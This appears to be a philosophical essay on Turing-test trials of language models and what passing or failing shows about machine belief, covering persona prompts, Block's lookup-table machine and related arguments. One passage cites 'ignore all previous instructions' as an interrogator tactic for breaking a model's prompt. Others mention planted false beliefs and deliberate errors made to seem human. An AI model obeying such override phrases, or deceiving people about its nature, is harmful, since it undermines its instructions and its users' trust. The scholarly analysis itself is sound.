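In 2014, the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. They had mistaken Turing's prediction for a pass mark, so the program needed to fool interrogators only 30 per cent of the time. It also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which Temtsin and colleagues suggest made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal to any program that fooled half the judges in a three-player game, but no program ever won it.

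In three-player games, the usual standard is now that interrogators must take the machine for the human at least half the time, because they would do so half the time by guessing. The choice of standard can decide the result. Suppose interrogators take a machine for the human in 40 per cent of games. It passes by the 30 per cent standard applied to Goostman but fails by the standard of one half. It passes by Turing's comparison only if men who imitate women fool interrogators in no more than 40 per cent of games.

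### Games with a single witness

In 2023, Jannai and colleagues reported on the largest trial, an online game called "Human or Not?" with only two players per game. More than 1.5 million people each chatted for two minutes with either another person or a language model. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of games against a model. Some human players pretended to be chatbots to mislead their partners, whereas the hidden human in Turing's versions has no reason to mislead the interrogator.

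In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled, five-minute version. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, 22 per cent of the time. They judged real people to be human more often than they did GPT-4. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to play someone young and "kind of sassy" who knew little and was bad at maths. Temtsin and colleagues compare this character to Goostman's Ukrainian boy.

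A game with one witness is easier for a machine in one respect, because an interrogator who trusts everybody can call every witness human. If there are two witnesses and exactly one is a machine, the interrogator has to choose between them.

### GPT-4.5 as an introverted young person

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then say which was the person. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

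The researchers told every language model that it was about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. This basic prompt also included background such as recent news. In some games they added a persona prompt, which instructed the model to be a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent.

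The table shows how often interrogators picked each machine as the human.

| | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

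GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three out of four games with its persona, but lost nearly two out of three without it. The version without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its score is not significantly below 50 per cent. This rule is lenient when there are few games. GPT-4.5 without a persona won only 32 of its 76 games on Prolific, yet its score was not significantly below half. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored well above half in both groups, so its pass does not depend on the rule's leniency.

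The researchers then ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants from Prolific. They used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of its games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Jones and Bergen conclude that at least three language models have passed the three-party test.

One could object that the models seemed human because of the persona they were given. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They still think it matters that the models did so much worse when they weren't told how to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to figure out how to do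 so.

Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks can't explain success in a three-party game, since the machine must seem more human than a real person does. This argument is less convincing, because if interrogators take slang as a sign of humanity, a model that uses it will beat a person who writes plainly. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a slangy 19-year-old.

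### A game without a clock

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as they could. At the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, they ran 37 games in which a computer imitated a human and 37 in which a man imitated a woman. Nobody took part in more than one game. The interrogator sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each player, and had practised on a dummy chatbot beforehand. There was no time limit. When ready, the interrogator stuck a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and one reading "HUMAN" on the other.

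The computer ran GPT-4-Turbo, and 36 of the 37 interrogators identified it. In the other game, only 16 of 37 told the man from the woman. (One sentence swaps these two results, but the rest of the paper makes clear which is which.) Interrogators were wrong in 3 per cent of the games with a machine and 57 per cent of the games with a man, so GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by Turing's comparison.

The 57 per cent does not differ significantly from half, so Turing's comparison and the standard of one half were nearly equivalent in this trial. Temtsin and colleagues still recommend running the man-woman game because it is closer to what Turing had in mind.

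### Why the results disagree

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that time limits explain the earlier successes. People in a hurry may ask simpler questions, and a chatbot can use up a fixed period by writing long answers. The evidence is mixed. In the five-minute games against Llama, interrogators did better when the game went on longer. On Prolific, Llama also won less often in the fifteen-minute games (56 per cent) than in the five-minute ones (65 per cent), although the difference could be chance. But in Christchurch the average game against the computer took about fourteen minutes, and half ended within twelve. Most of these interrogators therefore identified GPT-4-Turbo in less time than Jones and Bergen's interrogators spent on the games in which they failed to identify GPT-5.

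Temtsin and colleagues also found that the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. This is weak evidence that time doesn't matter, because only one interrogator misidentified the computer, so accuracy hardly varied. Interrogators also stopped when they felt sure, so the short games may have been the easy ones. To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to randomly assign interrogators different time limits and use the same model and prompt throughout.

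The model and its prompt probably explain more. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and its prompt in Christchurch described a chatty student who wrote in formal language, seldom asked questions and frequently made grammatical mistakes. This odd mixture seems less likely to win over an interrogator than an introvert who uses slang. The prompt also included an instruction to wait before answering, which a model can't follow by itself. The program around it has to delay the message, as Jones and Bergen's did. The effect of the persona on GPT-4.5 is the best evidence about any of these causes, because the researchers changed only the prompt.

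Some groups of interrogators also do better than others. The undergraduates in San Diego were better than the Prolific workers at finding the human, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. They asked more questions about logic and maths, but they did better with almost every kind of question. Most people in the Christchurch trial also came from a single university. In the San Diego trials, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably predicted who would be right.

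Researchers can also design the test so that it doesn't depend on the interrogators' skill at questioning. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) describes two comparisons in which the interrogators judged answers that people and GPT models had already written. In the second, 1,920 people made one judgement each, and GPT-5 also acted as an interrogator. A design like this could show whether people and models respond to different signs of humanity, but it can't show how well a model handles follow-up questions.

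Interrogators may do better when they can compare the machine directly with a human. In three-party games with older language models, they identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o with a persona passed for human in 77 per cent of two-party games. Interrogators chose it as the human in only 21 per cent of three-party games, but it had no persona in those, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from having a human rival.

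### Whether any model has passed

Rapaport thinks the question of whether language models have passed "the" Turing test is badly formed, because there are many similar tests. He would rather ask whether any system has consistently passed many of them before many judges. He compares the judges to those in a cooking contest, whose verdict depends partly on their own tastes. In his January 2026 assessment, language models had passed before "credulous" judges, who are ordinary people having a friendly conversation, and failed before "incredulous" ones, who are experts probing aggressively for features that intelligence requires.

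This describes public opinion well, but it is less informative about the tests. Rapaport defines a credulous judge as one who doesn't distinguish the machine from a person and an incredulous judge as one who can, so machines pass with the first and fail with the second by definition. It is still unclear how many experts would be incredulous judges in a blind test. Jones and Bergen didn't set out to recruit experts, and Temtsin and colleagues kept people from computer science and philosophy out of the games with the computer, in keeping with Turing's remark about the jury. Rapaport also lists features that he thinks language models lack, such as making and carrying out plans of their own, but allows that they may already have acquired some of them.

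Temtsin and colleagues call the claims of success premature, but they applied Turing's comparison to GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and only suggest that their result might extend to others. Jones and Bergen tested newer models but didn't have men imitate women. Measured against the 57 per cent from Christchurch, GPT-4.5 with its persona did much better, at 73 per cent, and GPT-5 and Llama did about as well. This benchmark is rough because it comes from different people on another continent, but GPT-4.5 did well enough that it would probably have passed by Turing's comparison too, at least in a short game with ordinary interrogators. The San Diego results don't show that a model could fool experts who had unlimited time.

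### Imitating a friend

Passing for a human is easier than passing for a particular person the interrogator knows. Wellyanto and colleagues devised a harder game, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the interrogator chats with a friend and with somebody imitating that friend, and has up to ten minutes to decide which is which. In thirty rounds played entirely by people, interrogators identified their real friend 17 times.

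The researchers then built a program to imitate the paper's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and could search about 434,000 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024. Its prompt also included the results of a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends took part, and nobody told them beforehand that a machine might be playing.

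In ten rounds, the program competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, and interrogators mistook the program for the author seven times. In another twenty rounds, it competed with the author himself, and interrogators made the same mistake seven times.

Seven wins out of ten sounds like a clear victory over the human impersonators, but it is too few rounds to tell. Suppose the interrogators had no idea and each tossed a coin. Ten tosses can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Of these, 120 contain exactly seven heads, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten. The chance of seven or more heads is therefore

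(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 176 / 1,024 ≈ 0.17.

If the interrogators had decided by tossing coins, a split of 7–3 or more lopsided would have occurred about a third of the time (a probability of 0.34). This figure counts splits in either direction, because an equally lopsided result against the program would have been just as striking. To bring the probability below the conventional threshold of 0.05, the program would have needed nine wins in ten rounds, or the same 70 per cent success rate over thirty rounds (21 wins).

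This also doesn't show that the interrogators were guessing, because the researchers' 95 per cent confidence interval for the program's success rate runs from 40 to 89 per cent. The program might be slightly worse than the author's friends at imitating him, or far better.

Temtsin and colleagues describe a small trial in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. They report the trial author's conclusion that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98 per cent probability of passing. That figure is 10/1,024, the chance of getting exactly nine heads in ten coin tosses. It shows that the interrogators probably weren't guessing, but it is not the probability that ChatGPT-4 would pass.

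The friends' explanations are more informative than the scores. Several noticed that the program overdid the author's style, for example by using too many emojis or repeating "Yo bruh". Another found it suspicious that the player didn't object to being called incompetent, because the author would have pushed back. One friend recognised the real author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The program was given the same exchange but didn't take up the subject.

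Such a reference could come up only by chance, because the rules limited players to set topics, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers wanted to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would make the game too easy. Those questions would also have tested whether a player knew a particular fact about the friendship.

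### What interrogators asked and how they decided

No rule stopped Jones and Bergen's interrogators from asking about particular facts, but few did. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, asking what the witness had done that day or did for a living. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, experiences or humour. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent, and tested its awareness of its situation, such as the weather, in 13 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. (The categories overlap.)

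Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least useful for telling humans from models. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about falling in love, so a good answer about it is weak evidence that the witness is human. Interrogators were right most often when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common way of getting a model to abandon its prompt. Few interrogators tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better at the task to begin with.

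Interrogators seldom based their verdicts on what a witness believed. Their most common reasons concerned style (27 per cent), such as a typing error, and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), such as a witness repeatedly avoiding questions. Many said they could "just tell". Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Interrogators were more likely than usual to be right when they relied on a gap in the witness's knowledge, since a person is more likely than a language model not to know something.

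These games differ a lot from questioning a model about Paris or cobalt. The typical five-minute conversation had eight messages, about four from each side, so the interrogator had little chance to rephrase a question or check what the witness would infer from an answer. Even in the fifteen-minute games, the typical interrogator sent each witness only about eleven messages. Showing too much knowledge can also reveal that a model is a machine, so denying things it would normally affirm can help it pass. When a model that has been told to be bad at maths gets a sum wrong, its answer is no better evidence of its beliefs than an actor's line is of the actor's.

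## What passing a stricter Turing test would show about belief

Most of these trials were short, and few interrogators asked questions that would show what a witness believed. Schwitzgebel suggests that language models might count as believers if they could pass a "sufficiently rigorous" Turing test, but he doesn't say how rigorous it must be. Organisers could lengthen the conversations, choose expert interrogators, have the same pair talk many times, or ask about particular beliefs. Each change would give better evidence about a machine's dispositions. But a machine can still pass only by pretending to be human, so it is hard to know which of its answers to take at face value.

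### Two hours with each candidate

The best-known stricter test is part of a bet. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with each of four candidates, who are the machine and three people the judges don't know. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human, and ranks the four from least to most human. The machine passes if it meets both of these conditions:

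- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the three people.

It can therefore pass even if every judge finds one of the people more human.

These sessions would allow much more questioning than the San Diego trials. At the pace of the fifteen-minute games there, a judge could send each candidate roughly 90 messages, or about 175 if having only one candidate at a time doubled the pace. However, only three people vote. If a machine had a 30 per cent chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others, its chance of fooling at least two would be

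3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

or about one in five. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't state how many of them the machine must pass. Nor do they require the judges to be experts.

*Turing's Brainchild* compares the Turing test to the net on a basketball hoop, because it turns an unreliable judgement into a clear result. Disputes over past trials suggest that this works only if people agree on the rules beforehand, as Kapor and Kurzweil did for their bet. Kurzweil was unimpressed by Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that supposedly passed in 2014. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to forecasters on the website Metaculus, who have given a machine an 85 per cent chance of passing in time.

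### What an expert could ask

Dennett's 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?" defends the unrestricted test, in which the interrogator may raise any subject. He compared it to a rough test for a great city, which a city passes if a visitor can, on any given day, hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A town could cheat by providing these things and little else, but a town that had them all would normally have much more. Similarly, Dennett thought that anything able to answer an interrogator's unpredictable questions well would also be able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

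The test could mislead because a developer who knows what interrogators usually ask can prepare a machine for those questions. Jones and Bergen did this on a small scale when they tried several personas and kept the best. Expert interrogators make such preparation harder because they can ask about anything and follow up on the answers.

Dennett borrowed one such question from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In the sentence "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence", "they" refers to the group. If "feared" replaces "advocated", "they" refers to the committee. A reader needs to know something about committees and parades to tell which is meant. Language models now handle such sentences easily, and their training text includes many famous examples, so an expert would have to invent new ones and then ask what follows from them.

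Turing mentioned a version of the test that comes closer to testing particular beliefs. Rapaport notes that Turing compared the game without its second player to an oral examination, which can show whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In Turing's example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would work as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one.

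Rapaport doubts whether a language model's explanations of its own output can be trusted, since the model may make them up afterwards. The second question, about winter, is a partial safeguard, because a witness who had only learned to say "it wouldn't scan" would probably say it again.

Repeated meetings would test whether a machine's answers stay consistent over time. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes Harnad's remark that someone who had corresponded with a pen-pal for a lifetime would not need to see the pen-pal to infer a mind. Harnad thought it would be arbitrary to deny a machine pen-pal a mind just because it was a machine. Over several years, a correspondent could check whether the machine still held its earlier opinions and whether it had reasons for any changes. A text-only model that starts every conversation afresh could not sustain such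 a correspondence unless someone supplied the earlier letters.

### Questions about breakfast cereal

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) accepts that a machine able to pass the Turing test would be intelligent, but doubts whether anyone could build one. He proposes "subcognitive" questions, which he thinks would defeat any machine that had not lived as people do, because they draw on associations that people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. For example, an interrogator might ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or whether "Flugly" would suit a glamorous film star. The interrogator puts such questions to a group of people beforehand, then sees which witness answers as they did.

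In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001), a simple program tried to answer questions like these by searching 350 million web pages for words that occurred together. Turney concluded that a computer without a body could answer them. A reply, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reports that the program failed even on simple ones, because it could not take account of context or how the words in a question were related. Language models learn much more from text than which words occur together, so we can infer little from the program's failure about how they would do.

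Adding subcognitive questions, such as whether Flugblogs is a good name for a cereal, would make the Turing test stricter without making it a better test of belief. These questions are better for identifying humans than for identifying believers. Someone who likes the name Flugblogs has unusual taste but isn't mistaken about cereal. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argues that subcognitive questions can even detect physical differences between the candidates. An intelligent alien with a different body could therefore fail the test while holding many true beliefs about what people eat for breakfast.

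### Adding a body

Harnad proposed another stricter test, the Total Turing Test, in which the candidate must do everything that people can do, among real objects and real people, and nobody can distinguish how it does these things from how people do them. In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hauser (1993) sets out Harnad's reasons and replies that passing even the verbal test is strong evidence of thought.

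One of Harnad's reasons for the Total Turing Test is that people judge one another by everything they do, not only by what they write. Hauser answers that everyday standards are much lower. People say that a dog wants to go out, although it would fail both Turing's test and Harnad's. Harnad's test might also exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. Hauser thinks that in practice people rely on "partial Turing Tests", which check for the abilities that go with a particular mental state.

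Harnad also suggested that the ability to use language must depend on the ability to perceive and handle things. Hauser replies that if fluent language does require bodily skills, a machine that passes the verbal test must already have them, so the bodily test adds nothing, and that if it doesn't, a machine's lack of bodily skills is no evidence that it lacks language. Text-only models have since produced fluent language without having handled anything. Harnad could still say that the words mean nothing to the models, but he would need a further argument.

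In his Chinese Room thought experiment, John Searle imagined himself following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. Chinese speakers would take his replies for a fluent speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. Hauser points out that this shows at most that something could pass the Turing test without understanding. That would refute a definition of understanding as passing the test, but the test could still be useful in practice, just as a pregnancy test is useful even if one can imagine a chemical that would fool it.

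Hauser argues that conversation and behaviour are the only evidence anyone has of other people's beliefs. If they are no evidence of belief in a machine, it is hard to see why they should be evidence of belief in a person. A sceptic can reply that a language model's fluency may come from imitation, but a behaviourist would not see that as a problem.

The Total Turing Test would settle whether a machine had the bodily dispositions that some behaviourists require for belief. But passing it requires far more than most particular beliefs involve. The nursing robot needn't be able to dance or ride a bicycle to believe that the pills are in the drawer. Nor would any amount of bodily skill show that it believed anything about cobalt.

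### How much a sample of answers can show

However strict the test, interrogators observe only some of what a machine would say and have to infer the rest. Suppose an examiner writes a huge set of questions about the chemical elements, including rewordings and questions that require inference. She draws 100 at random and puts each to a model in a new conversation, and the model gets them all right. If *p* is the proportion of the whole set that it would get wrong, the chance of this perfect score is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. It falls to 5 per cent when

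*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

A model that would fail on more than about 3 per cent of such questions has less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. After a perfect score, the examiner can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model's failure rate is below that level.

Even a model that failed on only 3 per cent of such questions would fail at least once in 78 per cent of conversations containing fifty of them, if its failures were independent. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1 per cent, the examiner would need 299 right answers in a row.

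The limit also applies only to questions of the kind she drew. A perfect score on questions about the elements doesn't measure the model's grasp of French geography. Because each question began a new conversation, the score also doesn't show what the model would say after an hour of the kind of pressure that made other models abandon the answer "Madrid".

Passing a Turing test doesn't give a percentage of this kind, because interrogators don't choose questions at random. A good interrogator notices a vague answer and pursues it. The questions aren't independent either, since an early answer can affect all the later ones. Searching for weaknesses may still be the better method, because an expert who tries and fails a hundred times to find a contradiction has probably learned more than random questions would reveal. How much more depends on the expert's skill at finding contradictions. Organisers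 could measure that skill by giving the same experts models with planted false beliefs, like those of Slocum and colleagues, and counting how many the experts detect.

### Speaking in character

*Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor's essay defending his side of the bet, treats the test as a test of whether a computer can impersonate a human. If a judge asks a machine about its childhood or its hands, the machine has to claim to have them in order to pass. The rules of the bet permit this, since they let every candidate, human or machine, invent a life story.

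The pretence extends to ordinary facts. In Turing's paper, an interrogator asks a witness to add 34,957 and 70,764. The witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine might make the same mistake on purpose to seem human.

Actors also say things they don't believe. Schwitzgebel says that preparing for a method-acting role can hide someone's usual dispositions. A man preparing to play a lover of plaid dungarees may praise them all week and still find them hideous. People can tell because they see him outside the role, for instance when he changes out of the dungarees before going out to dinner.

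It is harder to tell from words alone whether a speaker is sincere. Davidson imagined an actor whose part requires him to shout "Fire!" and insist that he means it. When a real fire breaks out, he shouts the same words at the audience in vain. No phrase can guarantee that a speaker is sincere, because an actor could use that phrase too. Rapaport makes the related point that one normally can't tell fiction from fact by the language alone.

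With a text-only model, an examiner has to compare its statements inside the game with its statements outside it. Suppose a model tells a judge that it grew up in Hull and often took the ferry to Rotterdam. When the test is over, the organisers tell it so and ask where it grew up. If it answers that it is a language model and had no childhood, the story about Hull was part of the game. But if a stranger asks in another conversation how to get from Yorkshire to the Netherlands without flying, and the model recommends the same ferry, it seems to have a belief* about the ferry that it used both in the game and outside it.

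Impersonation can even be evidence of belief. Someone who lies convincingly about growing up in Hull must know a lot about Hull. The organisers could ask the model to play a Spanish nurse and a retired pilot as well. Anything it relied on in every role would be better evidence of its beliefs* than what it said in only one role.

Shanahan, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, argued in 2023 that a chatbot is playing a role even when nobody has asked it to impersonate anyone, because the helpful assistant is itself a character. In their example, a model playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, so it seems never to have settled on a particular object.

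On this view, when the model says after the test that it had no childhood, it has only switched roles. A behaviourist can accept that and still distinguish the roles by how much of the model's behaviour each one covers. The model plays the person from Hull when told to, and returns to the assistant role when the instructions end. If it insisted on its childhood in Hull in every conversation, whatever depended on the answer, it would never say anything outside that role to compare with the story. A behaviourist who counts only speech would then have to say that it believed the story. That isn't absurd, since people also have false beliefs about their own lives.

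### Is the model telling anyone anything?

Frankish raises a more general doubt, about whether language models ever really tell anyone anything. He is generous to them about belief, for which he uses Dennett's test of successful prediction. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Honoré de Balzac, and it said that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It added that he was not in Rome that day, and that an admirer called Sally who wanted to see where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these answers without crediting the model with a belief about where Balzac married. (In another trial it said Paris.)

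He is much less willing to attribute desires to language models. People inform and warn one another because they need one another's help, but he argues that a model has no needs that communication could meet. He compares it to a chess computer, which we can understand perfectly well by supposing that it wants only to play chess. In his view, a language model wants only to play what he calls the chat game, whose rules require replies to be informative, true, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for one session, for example by asking for fiction. A Turing test would be a session in which a rule about seeming human replaces the rule about truth.

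Frankish admits that if we had only people's words to go on, we might well interpret them as playing the chat game too. We ascribe more desires to them because their talk fits with so much else that they do. This is a serious limitation of any purely verbal test, because the judge cannot see that other behaviour. If Frankish is right, even a perfect score could not show that a machine was telling the judge anything.

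His argument from needs is less persuasive for a software agent. If an agent warns its user that a command will erase her photographs and refuses to continue until she replies, it behaves as though it wants her to know. On Stalnaker's definitions, it doesn't matter that this desire doesn't come from a biological need.

Frankish also considers whether a model might have beliefs only about sentences. It would then believe that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good thing to say, rather than that Balzac was married there. He suspects that both descriptions would predict the same replies, so on his kind of theory they differ only in wording. Impersonation gives some reason to prefer the ordinary description, that the model has beliefs about Balzac. If the model plays someone who has never heard of Balzac, the sentence becomes a bad thing to say, but the model may still have the information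 and use it once it stops playing the role.

### What one could conclude from a pass

A machine that passes a Turing test with expert judges, two-hour sessions and several meetings over a year can imitate a believer, at least well enough to satisfy judges that good for as long as they questioned it. This follows almost from the definition of the test, and someone who thinks that machines believe nothing can accept it.

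It would also be reasonable to conclude that the machine has some beliefs*. To keep up a false life story for a year, it would have to remember what it had said, see what followed from it and draw on thousands of ordinary facts without contradicting itself. Belief* consists largely of dispositions like these, and a machine playing a role can have them because it needs them to play the role. But the judges might have missed some gaps, and Ned Block has objected that a machine could in principle give all the right answers without any intelligence.

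A pass is much weaker evidence that the machine has the particular beliefs it expresses, and an examiner would have to investigate these individually. The machine probably has the belief* that a ferry sails from Hull to Rotterdam, but probably not the belief* that it grew up in Hull. If it told a judge that prisons do more harm than good, the transcript might not show whether that opinion was the machine's or the character's. A short oral examination of a machine that openly admits to being one would provide more useful evidence about a particular belief than a long impersonation.

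Whether the machine has beliefs in the full sense depends more on the theory of belief than on the test. A behaviourist who counts only speech would say that a machine with the right linguistic dispositions has beliefs. One who requires bodily action would want something like Harnad's test, or at least the trials with the pills. Davidson would also ask about the machine's history with the things it talks about. For Schwitzgebel, the answer also depends on whether the machine is conscious, and a longer conversation does little to settle that. Hauser would accept a pass as good evidence of real thought, and he rejects the idea that private experience could outweigh everything a machine says and does.

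### What a failure would show

Turing conceded that his game might be weighted too heavily against machines. Hauser infers from this that a machine that fails "needn't be denied a mind". An honest machine would fail as soon as a judge asked whether it was human. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without its persona prompt, but nobody would suppose that the prompt gave it its beliefs about Paris.

Even a wrong answer may have little to do with what a machine believes. Grzankowski and colleagues compare language models' trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" to a failure of perception. A model may receive the word in three pieces, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to its letters. They also mention an experiment in which psychologists ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was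 Noah's.

A failure is evidence that a machine lacks a belief only if it concerns that belief and has no better explanation. If a machine puts Rotterdam in Belgium in three separate conversations, and nothing in its role calls for the mistake, it probably doesn't have the belief* that Rotterdam is in the Netherlands. Judges who identify it as a machine because it never makes a typing error learn nothing about where it thinks Rotterdam is.

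## The lookup-table machine: same behaviour, different workings

A judge who questions a machine about Rotterdam learns what it says, but not how it arrives at its answers. The American philosopher Ned Block holds a view he calls psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) supports this view by describing a machine that would always reply sensibly and yet, he thinks, have no intelligence. By intelligence he means the possession of thought or reason, so such a machine would presumably have no beliefs either.

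### Strengthening the Turing test

Before attacking the Turing test as a definition of intelligence, Block fixes its more obvious faults. If being intelligent just meant passing the test, it would make no sense to ask whether a machine had passed by luck, so he replaces passing with a disposition to pass. The judges might also reject an intelligent machine because of its machine-like style, or be fooled by a program like ELIZA, whose inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judges and grants behaviourists, for the sake of argument, that they can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. Intelligence would then be a disposition to reply sensibly to any remarks, including those nobody happens to make.

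Defining intelligence as a disposition to reply sensibly still faces counterexamples. An intelligent machine might stay silent because it thinks silence is in its interest, and a paralysed person may be unable to reply. So Block replaces the disposition with a capacity. Roughly, a disposition consists of facts of the form "given input *i*, it produces output *o*", and a capacity of facts of the form "given internal state *s* and input *i*, it produces output *o*". The silent machine has the capacity because it would reply sensibly if its aims were different. Block calls the result the neo-Turing Test conception, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

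The standard objections to behaviourism, including Chisholm and Geach's, do not affect this version. Someone who wants to seem in pain can fake pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how anyone could imitate intelligence perfectly, on every subject, without being intelligent.

### A reply for every conversation

Block imagines a test that lasts an hour, in which the judge and the machine take turns to type one sentence each. English has a finite number of words, and a typist can produce only so many in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite too. The machine works as follows:

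1. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation that could fit into the hour and in which all the second speaker's sentences are sensible.
2. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.
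4. The machine continues in this way until the hour is over.

This machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types because its programmers have already stored the replies. It has the capacity that the neo-Turing Test conception requires, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and stored it.

Block denies that the same is true of every machine people build. He argues that if engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then showed would be its own. He also distinguishes his machine from a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because somebody at the other end hears the questions. His machine has the capacity to reply by itself, since its programmers finished their work before the judge arrived. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent if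 a cosmic accident had produced the same table, because its processing would be just as elementary.

Block's psychologism allows that creatures with minds unlike ours can think. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he argues, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because psychologists found that their minds worked differently. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, looking them up, doesn't count as intelligent.

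To show that he isn't giving "intelligent" a new meaning, Block tells a story about chess. Jones seems to be a genius because he plays two grandmasters at once, using each one's moves against the other. People who discover the trick stop admiring him, but a behaviourist can explain this by pointing out that Jones lacks a disposition a genius would have. If one grandmaster went home, Jones would have no idea what to play. Block's machine has no comparable gap during its hour, so the story supports psychologism less than it first seems to.

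### From intelligence to belief

Block thinks the standard objections already defeat behaviourist accounts of belief, so he uses his machine to argue against behaviourist accounts of intelligence. The machine is still a problem for behaviourists about belief who think they have answered those objections, for example by defining belief and desire together. However, not everything Block says about intelligence applies to belief.

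Moving from dispositions to capacities doesn't help with belief. Most people have the capacity to insist for an hour that Lyon is the capital of France, and would if somebody paid them enough, but they don't believe it. A behaviourist about belief therefore has to keep dispositions, and allow for excuses such as Joe's gunman.

The machine's random choices also matter more for belief. A sensible speaker could hold that prisons do more harm than good, or the opposite, so the machine might defend one opinion in the morning and the other in the afternoon. It would have no settled belief about prisons, even by a behaviourist's standards. Block's second version avoids this. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on, which produces a tree of conversations. They might always write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

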